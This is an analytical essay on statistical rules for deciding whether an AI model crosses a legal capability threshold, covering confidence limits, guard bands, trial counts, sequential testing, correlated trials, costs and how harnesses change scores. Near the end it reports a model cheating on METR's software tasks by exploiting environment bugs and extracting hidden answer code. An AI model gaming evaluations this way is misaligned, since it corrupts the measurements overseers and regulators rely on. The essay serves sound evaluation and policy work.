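Even in cybersecurity, the amount of computing a fixed dollar budget buys changes over time. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, so an unchanged model could cross the limit because computing became cheaper. It argues that this is a real increase in danger, since many more people can afford an attack once its price falls from $100,000 to $1,000. The regulator would still have to specify which prices apply and how often developers must recalculate. Irregular also recommends a buffer to account for attackers who use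 better tools than the testers did.

A model's failure to solve a task is also hard to interpret without knowing how much testers spent on it. Irregular contrasts a complex task that a model has not solved after $10,000 of computing with one that testers abandoned after $2. Under a rule with a $1,000 budget, the second result is almost no evidence that the model is below the limit. Developers should report the number of attempts and successes and the money spent on each task. A regulator could then recalculate the result for a different attacker without asking for new tests, as long as the testers had made enough attempts.

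## Deciding by a confidence limit when the result is uncertain

Some results will fall so close to the threshold that the confidence interval includes it, whether the legislature measures average success or success within a budget. A statute can settle these cases in advance by stating how sure the regulator must be before it decides, and whether a model counts as above or below the threshold when the evidence is too weak.

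### One result under three decision rules

Suppose a model completes the simulated network attack in 45 of 100 trials, and the duty begins at a true success rate of 50%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%. A regulator could apply any of three decision rules:

- **Observed rate.** The duty begins if the observed rate is 50% or more. The model scored 45%, so it has not reached the threshold.
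- **Proof of presence.** The duty begins only if the lower end of the interval is at or above 50%. The lower end is 35%, so the model has not reached the threshold.
- **Proof of absence.** The duty begins unless the upper end of the interval is below 50%. The upper end is 55%, so the model has reached the threshold.

The first two rules give the same answer for this result. With 55 successes they would give different answers, because the observed rate would be above the limit but the lower end of the interval would be below it, at 45%.

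The rules also differ in how often they miss a dangerous model above the limit and how often they needlessly burden one below it. The table shows both error rates in a 100-trial test, for one model with a true success rate of 60% and another with 40%.

| Rule | Successes needed for "reached" | Chance of missing the 60% model | Chance of burdening the 40% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 50 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
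| Proof of presence | 61 | 54% | under 0.01% |
| Proof of absence | 40 | under 0.01% | 54% |

A rule that requires proof that the capability is present almost never burdens a harmless model, but it misses the 60% model more than half the time. A rule that requires proof that the capability is absent tends instead to burden harmless models.

The statute must also fix the confidence level. If a model's true success rate were exactly 50%, the chance of seeing 45 or fewer successes would be about 18%. A proof-of-absence rule that allowed a 20% chance of missing such a model would therefore exempt a model with 45 successes from the duty, while a rule that allowed only a 10% chance would not. Using one end of a 95% interval, as above, allows a 2.5% chance.

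### Weighing a missed model against a needless burden

A regulator can choose between these rules by comparing the costs of the errors. Let q be the probability that the model is above the limit, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and B the cost of a needless burden. Imposing the duty wastes (1 − q) × B on average, and not imposing it costs q × M. The regulator should therefore impose it when

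q > B / (B + M)

To calculate q from a test result, the regulator has to assume how likely each success rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, 45 successes in 100 trials leave about a 16% probability that the true rate is 50% or more. The duty is then worth imposing if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a needless burden. On the same assumption, the observed-rate rule gives the two errors equal weight. Proof of absence with a 95% interval gives a miss roughly 40 times the weight of a needless burden, and proof of presence reverses that ratio.

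Nobody can estimate the harm from a missed model exactly, but the burden on the developer is easier to estimate and depends on the duty. Notifying a regulator costs little, so it seems reasonable to require notice unless testing shows that the capability is absent. Withholding a finished model for a year could cost its developer a lot of money, so a legislature might want stronger evidence of the capability before requiring that. The same test could be used for both duties, with 45 successes enough to require notice but not enough to stop a release. OpenAI also resolved doubt in favour of the duty when it made precautionary classifications of its own models.

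### Guard bands in physical measurement

Inspectors of physical goods face the same choice when a measured value falls near a limit. The main international guide to such decisions is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106. It is published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body concerned with official measurements.

The simplest rule in the guide, simple acceptance, compares the measured value directly with the limit. It is also called "shared risk" because the producer and the consumer each bear some of the risk of a wrong decision. For a value at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%.

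The alternative is to add a margin to the limit, called a guard band. In guarded acceptance, an inspector passes an item only if its measured value is inside the limit by at least that margin, which protects the consumer. Guarded rejection protects the person under inspection, because the inspector acts only if the value exceeds the limit by the margin. The guide illustrates guarded rejection with a speeding ticket. If a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding need a reading of at least 107 km/h. A driver measured at 104 km/h gets no ticket, although he was very probably speeding.

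In AI tests, guarded acceptance corresponds to proof of absence and guarded rejection to proof of presence. A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty, which limits the chance of wrongly passing an item to 2.3% if errors are normally distributed. With 100 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 5 percentage points. The band is therefore 10 points wide and lowers the decision value from 50% to 40%, almost the same value as the confidence interval gives. With 1,000 trials, the band shrinks to about 3 points. The EU code's "appropriate" safety margin could include a component calculated this way, so that developers who measured more precisely would need a smaller margin.

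OIML illustrates the trade-off in using guard bands with a factory that makes precision resistors. Of every 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification. After measuring each one and applying narrow guard bands at both limits, the factory accepts 84, of which 83 meet the specification, and rejects 16, of which 7 meet it. The share of faulty resistors among those it sells falls from 10% to about 1%. Wider bands would catch more of the faulty resistors but scrap more of the good ones. The guide calls the choice of width a business or policy decision that can't be made from statistics alone.

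Inspectors can also use simple acceptance if the measurement is precise enough. In one example from legal metrology, they compare an instrument's error directly with the permitted maximum, but only if the uncertainty is no more than a third of that maximum. An AI statute could similarly allow a plain average once testers had narrowed the confidence interval to a stated width. This would exclude results from ten trials, such as AISI's, but keep the rule simple for well-tested models.

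### The 80–125% rule for generic drugs

Drug regulators have used a confidence-interval rule for decades. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must usually show that the body absorbs it at about the same rate and to about the same extent as the original. In a typical study, volunteers take both products on separate occasions in random order, and the company measures the drug's peak concentration in their blood and their total exposure to it over time.

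The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out the decision rule in its 2001 *Guidance for Industry*. For each measure, the company calculates the ratio of the two products' averages, with a 90% confidence interval. The whole interval must lie within set limits, usually 80% to 125%. This amounts to two tests, each with a 5% chance of error, one to rule out too little absorption and the other too much.

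Suppose a generic drug's average is 95% of the original's. In a large study, the interval might run from 88% to 103%, and the drug would pass. In a small study with the same average, the interval might run from 78% to 116%, and the drug would fail. It would fail even though nobody has shown that it differs from the original, because the company has to show that it is similar enough.

The company can reduce the risk of failure by planning a larger study. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024) uses the same limits. It advises companies to recruit enough volunteers for at least an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, assuming the products are in fact equivalent.

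In May 2026, FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* replaced the 2001 guidance. It includes separate methods for highly variable drugs and for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where small differences in dose can cause serious harm. The 2022 draft recommended that narrow-index drugs pass both the usual limits and a second test that accounts for the original drug's variability, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Legislators could likewise require stronger evidence that a model cannot help with biological weapons than that it lacks less dangerous abilities.

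### Where the comparison with AI fails

These methods require better measurements than AI tests yet provide. OIML's guide applies to an item with a single measurable property that has an "essentially unique true value", and it assumes that testers have corrected every significant systematic error they know of. A laboratory can check an ohmmeter against a calibrated standard to see whether it reads too high or too low. No institute holds a model certified to succeed in exactly 50% of network attacks, so testers can't check a simulated network in the same way. If weak prompts lower a model's success rate by ten percentage points, running more trials only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

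The test tasks are also only a proxy for the harm. Waste water tests measure mercury, which is itself the dangerous substance, whereas success in a simulation is evidence of what a model might do to a real network with people defending it. The confidence interval of 35% to 55% doesn't account for this difference. Drug regulators also use a proxy when they measure blood levels instead of recovery from illness, but their inference is much safer because the generic contains the same active ingredient as a drug they have already approved.

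A confidence limit can therefore determine who bears the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials and, in some designs, from a limited set of tasks. A legislature that also wants to allow for poor elicitation or unrealistic tests needs to add a further margin, set by expert judgement.

### Certification against a publicly fixed failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a proof-of-absence rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that control a car's brakes. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of inputs over which it applies, ε. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than δ.

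The authority fixes δ in advance, so anyone who repeats the test knows which number to compare the result with. Levy and Perl liken δ to a speed limit, which also reflects a judgement about how many accidents society will accept. They would require the developer to retest after any material update.

The calculation uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these values and estimates how often an alteration would cause an error. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded values.

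The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is cautious. For 45 successes in 100 trials, it gives an upper bound of about 59%, compared with 55% from the exact interval. The difference is much greater for rare failures. In their braking example, Levy and Perl set δ at one failure in a billion hours, a standard borrowed from aviation. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. An exact calculation for simple pass-or-fail trials would require about 5 billion trials without a failure, still far beyond most test budgets.

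Levy and Perl acknowledge that the conservative bound could deny certificates to systems that are safe enough. They present the braking case as a proof of concept, not a certification of a real system. They also report that the normal distribution often doesn't fit when the tools are applied to language models. In those cases the formal guarantee is lost.

A capability threshold doesn't need these particular tools. If each trial is a success or a failure, the exact interval doesn't require a normal distribution, and a limit of 50% is much easier to test than one in a billion. The useful part of the proposal is its first stage, in which an authority publicly commits to the limit and the conditions. The authority should fix the confidence level at the same time, because the same result can pass at one level and fail at another. Levy and Perl don't include the confidence level among the authority's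 two parameters.

### A pass mark that left the leading model undecided

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) applied an interval rule to 28 current models. The benchmark tests knowledge of the rules Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the state subsidises and which vaccines it funds. A high score is desirable here, so the pass mark is a minimum.

Epstein wrote the decision rule before running any model. Models fail if the leading model's whole 95% interval is below the pass mark, and pass if it is all above. If the interval crosses the mark, the verdict is undecided and more questions are needed. He raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% in September 2026, after seeing results, because he considered an error rate of one in ten too high for clinical rules.

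The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. That interval includes both the 90% and 95% marks, so the verdict is undecided under either. Under a rule based on the observed rate, the model would have passed at 90% and failed at 95%, so the late increase from 90% to 95% would have determined the verdict. Epstein discloses that the increase made a verdict of failure easier to reach, and that such a verdict would have justified continuing his project.

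At the same observed rate, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95%. With the existing 137 questions, a model would need at least 136 correct answers to pass. A single doctor wrote the answer key, and Epstein has already found that one of its answers, on rheumatic fever, was out of date. If two of the answers credited to the leading model turned out to be wrong, its interval would fall to between 85.3% and 94.9% and the verdict would change to failure. The interval doesn't allow for errors in the key or variation between runs.

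A further problem is that the rule tests whichever model leads the table without correcting for luck. The highest of 28 noisy scores is more likely than the others to be high by luck. A law that tested each model separately against a fixed limit would avoid this problem for individual classifications.

Epstein suggests that regulators could one day require models inside clinical products to meet a standard like this. A researcher can leave the result undecided and write more questions, but a regulator has to say what the developer may do in the meantime. The three-way rule in effect requires proof that the capability is absent if the duties apply until the developer resolves the doubt, and proof that it is present if they don't. The "undecided" label is still useful because it shows that more testing could change the classification.

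### The burden on models with few trials

The main objection to proof of absence is that nearly every model tested on few trials would count as having reached the threshold. With a threshold of 50% and five trials or fewer, even a model that failed every time would count, because the upper end of the interval would still be above 50%. With ten trials, a model stays below the threshold only if it succeeds at most once. AISI's results of three and six successes would both count as "reached", and a model with a true success rate of 30% would be subject to the duty after about 85% of ten-trial tests. Applying the duty to so many weaker models could waste the regulator's attention and the developers' money.

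Defenders can reply that the developer can run more trials. With 100 trials, the chance of burdening the 30% model falls from 85% to about 2%. At the $40 a run that Irregular reported for its network challenge, those trials would cost about $4,000, which is trivial for a company training frontier models. Proof of presence instead gives developers a reason to test less, since fewer trials make regulation less likely. A developer that ran only five trials could never reach the threshold, because even five successes would leave the lower end of the interval at 48%.

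This reply is convincing for models well below the limit. Closer to the limit, a model with a true rate of 45% would still be subject to the duty after about 87% of 100-trial tests. That burden is needless, but perhaps not serious, since the model is nearly as capable as those the legislature meant to cover. The burden is harder to defend when each trial takes days or needs human experts, and a regulator might then have to pay for some tests or accept a lower confidence level.

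The incentive to test more can also lead a developer to keep testing until it gets a favourable result. It can repeat the whole test and submit the lowest score, or add trials in batches and stop once the interval falls below the limit. Epstein acknowledges that his rule has this problem because he set no maximum number of questions. Drug regulation offers a partial remedy. Under FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), companies must submit every study of the same formulation, including failed ones, and should explain the failures. An AI statute could require the same disclosure and make developers register the number of trials before they begin.

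## How many trials a classification needs

A developer that must register its number of trials in advance has to know how many will be enough. That depends on the limit, how far below it the model really is, and whether the trials are independent, which they often aren't.

### What an unbroken run of failures can show

The simplest case is a model that fails every trial. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability equals 5%, because a model with any higher rate would fail every trial less than one time in twenty:

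upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails AISI's simulated network attack in all ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%, so its true success rate could still be about one in four. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 straight failures, and bringing it below 1% takes 299. A proof-of-absence rule that uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval requires 72 and 368 straight failures, respectively.

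A classification needs many more trials if the law counts success within several attempts. Suppose the duty begins when an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success in k attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a model is below this limit, a tester needs about 4.3 × k trials without a success, because log 0.05 / log 0.5 ≈ 4.3. For 100 attempts, that means 433 trials. If the law states the limit as a budget, and the tester and the attacker pay the same price per run, the tester has to spend about 4.3 times the attacker's budget on each task. That is $4,300 for an attacker with $1,000, and $4.3 million for one with $1 million.

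### Allowing for a few successes

A model with a true success rate of 1% is well below a 5% limit, yet it gets through 59 trials without a success only 55% of the time. The chance that a test clears a model that deserves to be cleared is the test's power. A developer can raise it by running more trials in exchange for a few permitted successes:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a 1% model passes |
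|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

In every row, a model with a true rate of 5% passes at most 5% of the time, so the longer tests help the developer without protecting the public less.

Power falls as the model's true rate approaches the limit. A model with a true rate of 4% would pass the 124-trial test only about 12% of the time. *KinyaMed* (2026) gives similar figures for a medical test in which a system may label no more than 1% of critical cases as routine. A system with a true error rate of 0.2% needs 720 cases for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.5% needs 2,470. A developer therefore has to guess the true rate before choosing the number of trials. AISI similarly says that confidence in an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous should fall as test results approach the threshold.

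Many published tests are too small to support the claims based on them. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test. The tester assumes that the model's true success rate is at the limit, calculates the probability that such a model would succeed no more often than the tested model did, and rejects the assumption only if that probability is small enough. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability had too little statistical power at the limits implied by their policy claims.

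Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the sizes of eight named safety test sets with the number of prompts needed to support a given limit. Most of the sets measure harmful answers rather than successful attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that complies with one harmful request in a thousand would produce no harmful answers in 59% of runs through AdvBench, a set of 520 such requests.

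### How far a clean result should change a regulator's mind

Kaur also measures how strong the evidence from a clean result is, meaning a result with no harmful answers. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate, so the regulator should then be 93% confident in the lower rate. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate, and confidence in it rises from 50% to 56%.

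If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the regulator starts from even odds, Kaur requires a clean result to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That requires 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. A rate of 0.001% requires about 921,000 prompts, more than nine times the 100,000 independent trials that Kaur treats as the practical maximum.

Kaur argues that a test with no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong. This is correct but easy to misread. At the rates Kaur compares, one harmful answer in 520 is also evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate of 1% would produce about five. Kaur accepts that one reproduced success is enough to show that a model can do something at all.

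A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones needs fewer trials. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of expert attackers runs campaigns that succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But a campaign counts as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attackers base each prompt on the last answer. The team also has to measure its 90% success rate on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

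### Stopping a test early

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes trials when the answer becomes clear early. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after every trial. Suppose the limit is a 5% success rate and a harmless model's true rate is 1%. A failure is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, times as probable for the harmless model as for a model at the limit, while a success is one fifth as probable. The tester multiplies these ratios together as the results come in. If the product reaches 20, the tester clears the model. If it falls to one tenth, the test ends and the duty applies.

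Under this rule, a model passes after 73 straight failures, and each success adds about 39 trials to that number. Two successes in the first 24 trials end the test, and the model does not pass. A model with a true success rate of 1% passes about 95% of the time and needs about 108 trials on average. A test with a fixed number of trials and a similar pass rate needs between 153 and 181. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report needing up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a larger reduction, from 109 trials to about 52 on average, for checking that an agent still passes 90% of its tests.

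If a model's rate lies between the two rates, at 3% for instance, the product can stay between the two boundaries for a long time, so a statute would need a maximum number of trials and a default result. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that stopping points may differ from run to run, which makes results harder to reproduce. A regulator repeating a developer's test should therefore expect to stop after a different number of trials, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

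The tester also has to fix the stopping rule beforehand. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that both the sequential test and the fixed one become invalid if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. Suppose a developer checks its results after 59, 93, 124 and 153 trials and stops once they satisfy the matching row of the table above. Each check alone would clear a model at the 5% limit no more than 5% of the time, but the four checks together clear it about 11% of the time. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) describes "anytime-valid" methods, which allow a check after every result.

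*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software AISI built to end a test early once the estimate is precise enough, normally when its 97% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is less than five percentage points wide. In nine experiments with about 2,000 planned trials each, the software would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which gives rare successes more time to appear. The lowest success rate in the nine experiments was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch checked it separately.

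These savings apply to estimating a score, which is a different task from classifying a model. An interval from 48% to 52% is precise enough for the program to stop, but if the legal limit is 50%, it doesn't show whether the model is above or below the limit.

### Testing several capabilities

The EU code requires capability tiers for four kinds of risk. Suppose a model is exactly at the limit for all four, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one will wrongly clear it.

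Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With four tests, each is allowed a 1.25% chance of error, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 86. The Simes correction is less strict. The tester ranks the four results from strongest to weakest evidence of absence and compares their error probabilities, in that order, with cutoffs of 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5%. If any error probability is at or below its cutoff, the tester can reject the claim that the model has all four capabilities, though the Simes test alone doesn't show which ones it lacks.

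A statute needs to correct for multiple tests if each capability triggers its own duty, because four tests give a developer four chances to escape a duty by luck. No correction is necessary if the developer escapes only when the model passes all four tests, because a dangerous model still has to pass the test for the capability it has. However, this rule makes a harmless model more likely to fail by chance. A model with a true rate of 1% on each capability would pass all four 124-trial tests only about 58% of the time.

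*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that studies of how much a model helps people do harm use lenient corrections for multiple tests and be large enough to detect a worrying effect 95% of the time. These studies usually start from the assumption that the model gives no help, so a strict correction can hide a real danger. A proof-of-absence test starts from the assumption that the danger is present, so a strict correction protects the public. A law that only required "correction for multiple tests" could make the public safer or less safe, depending on which assumption the developer started from.

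### When 1,000 trials are worth 39

All the numbers so far assume independent trials. If a law concerns a broad ability, repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence of it, because a task that is easy for the model tends to be easy every time. The usual correction divides the number of trials by a "design effect":

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per task, and ρ is the within-task correlation, the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. ρ is 1 if each task always gives the same result and 0 if the tasks are equally hard for the model.

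With 20 tasks, 50 trials each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 1,000 trials are worth about 39 independent ones. The same 1,000 trials are worth much more if the tester spreads them over more tasks:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 39 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

No number of repeats could make the 20 tasks worth more than 40 independent trials at this correlation.

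If the model fails all 1,000 trials on the 20 tasks, the simple formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its true success rate, or about 7.4% with 39 effective trials. Kaur warns that using effective trials in the simple formula is only an approximation, and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. When every trial fails, the results contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so the tester has to borrow a value from other tests or assume a high one.

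A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it on two public tests, running most models 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The lowest value came from GAIA's hardest questions, on which GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time. Neither test covers dangerous abilities, so a regulator would need to measure the correlation again for network attacks or biology.

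A developer that doesn't state its unit of analysis can make its results impossible to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an older model, gave at least one worrying response to four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts, so a reader can't calculate how many responses were bad.

### Clustered errors, mixed models and more tasks

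The easiest remedy is a clustered standard error. In a balanced test, such as the one with 20 tasks, the tester averages the trials on each task and calculates the uncertainty from the spread of the 20 averages. If the overall success rate is 50%, this gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the tester treats all 1,000 trials as independent. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a basic formula for confidence intervals that wrongly treats all trials as independent, although they later analyse the two kinds of variation correctly.

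A generalised linear mixed model uses more of the information in the results. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between them. It estimates these values together and treats the questions as a sample from a wider population. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its AI 800-3 publication, says that this method gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower confidence intervals for performance on the wider population. The extra precision relies on assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, which the tester can partly check.

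NIST also uses the method to separate variation between questions from variation between runs. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table problems showed more consistent results from run to run, but success rates varied more between problems. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore add more table problems rather than repeat the same ones, and would gain relatively more from repeats on the logic questions.

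Adding tasks is usually the best remedy, because better analysis can't make 20 tasks represent a field they don't cover. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 trials, assuming that tasks vary five times as much as runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. If tasks and runs vary equally, it is still 65% lower. Repeating the same tasks is the right remedy if the law regulates only the score on a named set of tasks.

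### What the trials cost

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on shared tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 each. Harder tests cost more. A single pass through GAIA with a frontier model can cost $2,829, or about $17 a question if it covers the 165 questions in the public validation set. Cost also depends on the supporting software. In one comparison, the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

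Long cyber tasks cost even more. According to AISI, reliable results on difficult ones may require several repeated attempts, each using tens of millions of tokens. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, attempts at software repairs averaged about 430,000 tokens. Pilditch mentions individual agent tasks that cost hundreds of dollars. The table multiplies three possible prices per attempt by the number of consecutive failures needed for each of three limits.

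| Cost per trial | 5% limit (59 trials) | 1% limit (299 trials) | 0.1% limit (2,995 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.84, the leaderboard's average | $110 | $550 | $5,500 |
| $40, as in Irregular's network challenge | $2,400 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| $300, an assumed price for a long task | $18,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |

A company that trains frontier models can afford nearly all of these. But cost does force researchers to cut their samples. Mustahsan and colleagues used 50 of FRAMES' 824 questions, and ran one expensive research agent eight times per question instead of 64.

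For long tasks, a shortage of different tasks is a bigger obstacle than money. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5 and each task is attempted ten times, a tester needs 33 tasks to reach 59 effective trials and 165 to reach 299. AISI had two simulated networks, and METR's whole collection has 228 tasks of all lengths.

The required numbers of trials are feasible for short tasks that a computer can grade, such as quiz questions and small hacking challenges. Testers can produce hundreds of these tasks and run each a few times, which makes a limit of 1% practical, and 0.1% possible when runs cost little. For attacks on whole networks, a limit of 50% is realistic. If a model passes with at most five successes in 20 independent trials, one with a true success rate of 20% would pass about 80% of the time. Ten attempts on each of eleven simulated networks would be equivalent to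 about 20 independent trials. A 5% limit on the same ability would require building dozens of networks.

Running enough trials is harder in biology. Testers can ask a model thousands of questions, but they cannot realistically run 299 trials of whether it helps a novice in the laboratory, because each trial requires a person and lab space.

Gaps in test coverage remain even when many trials are feasible. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) represents an evaluation as a series of tests ordered by the severity of the danger they detect. The most severe danger that a model demonstrates is only a lower bound on what it can do. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level above the legal limit, the chance of failing to detect that a model has passed the limit is exp(−r × d), where r is the tests' sensitivity and d is how far past the limit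 the model is. A regulator with few tests just above the limit will therefore tend to detect this late, and repeating tests for less severe dangers won't help.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If a legislature demanded statistical proof that a model cannot succeed even rarely on long tasks, or in real laboratory work, nearly every advanced model would be subject to the duty by default.

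## How far test conditions change the result

More trials narrow the uncertainty about a model's success rate under one set of test conditions, but they don't show what the rate would be with better tools, a larger token budget or a different scoring rule. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed AISI's simulated network attack with a budget under 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every attempt at 20 million would probably have recorded only failures, even from the version of Claude Mythos Preview that succeeded in six of ten attempts. After 1,000 such failures, the usual formula would put the upper bound on the model's success rate at 0.3%.

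### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares how efficiently models and humans use their moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, gives it tools and manages its memory.

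The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which is called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings of reasoning effort:

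| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score with the adapter was 99.9%, 37 points above the best Standard score of 62.7%. Even at the lowest effort setting, the score with the adapter was 34 points above the best Standard score. Higher spending doesn't explain the difference, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

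OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

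ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings people use in practice. OpenAI has the better argument for a capability threshold, because someone misusing the model could have the same features. But a developer's interest would change if the score triggered a legal duty. If the limit were 80%, OpenAI would have reason to prefer the Standard harness.

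Scores for different models are also comparable only if they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. A law that used Sol as a reference model would have to require that both models be tested in the same way.

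### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can affect results as much as tools do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

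METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The second interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

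If the legal limit were 48 hours, Sol would fall below it under METR's standard rule, even if the law required proof that a model lacked the capability, because the whole interval is below 48 hours. Sol would be above the limit under the same law if METR discarded the cheating attempts, and running more trials would not settle which way of handling those attempts is right.

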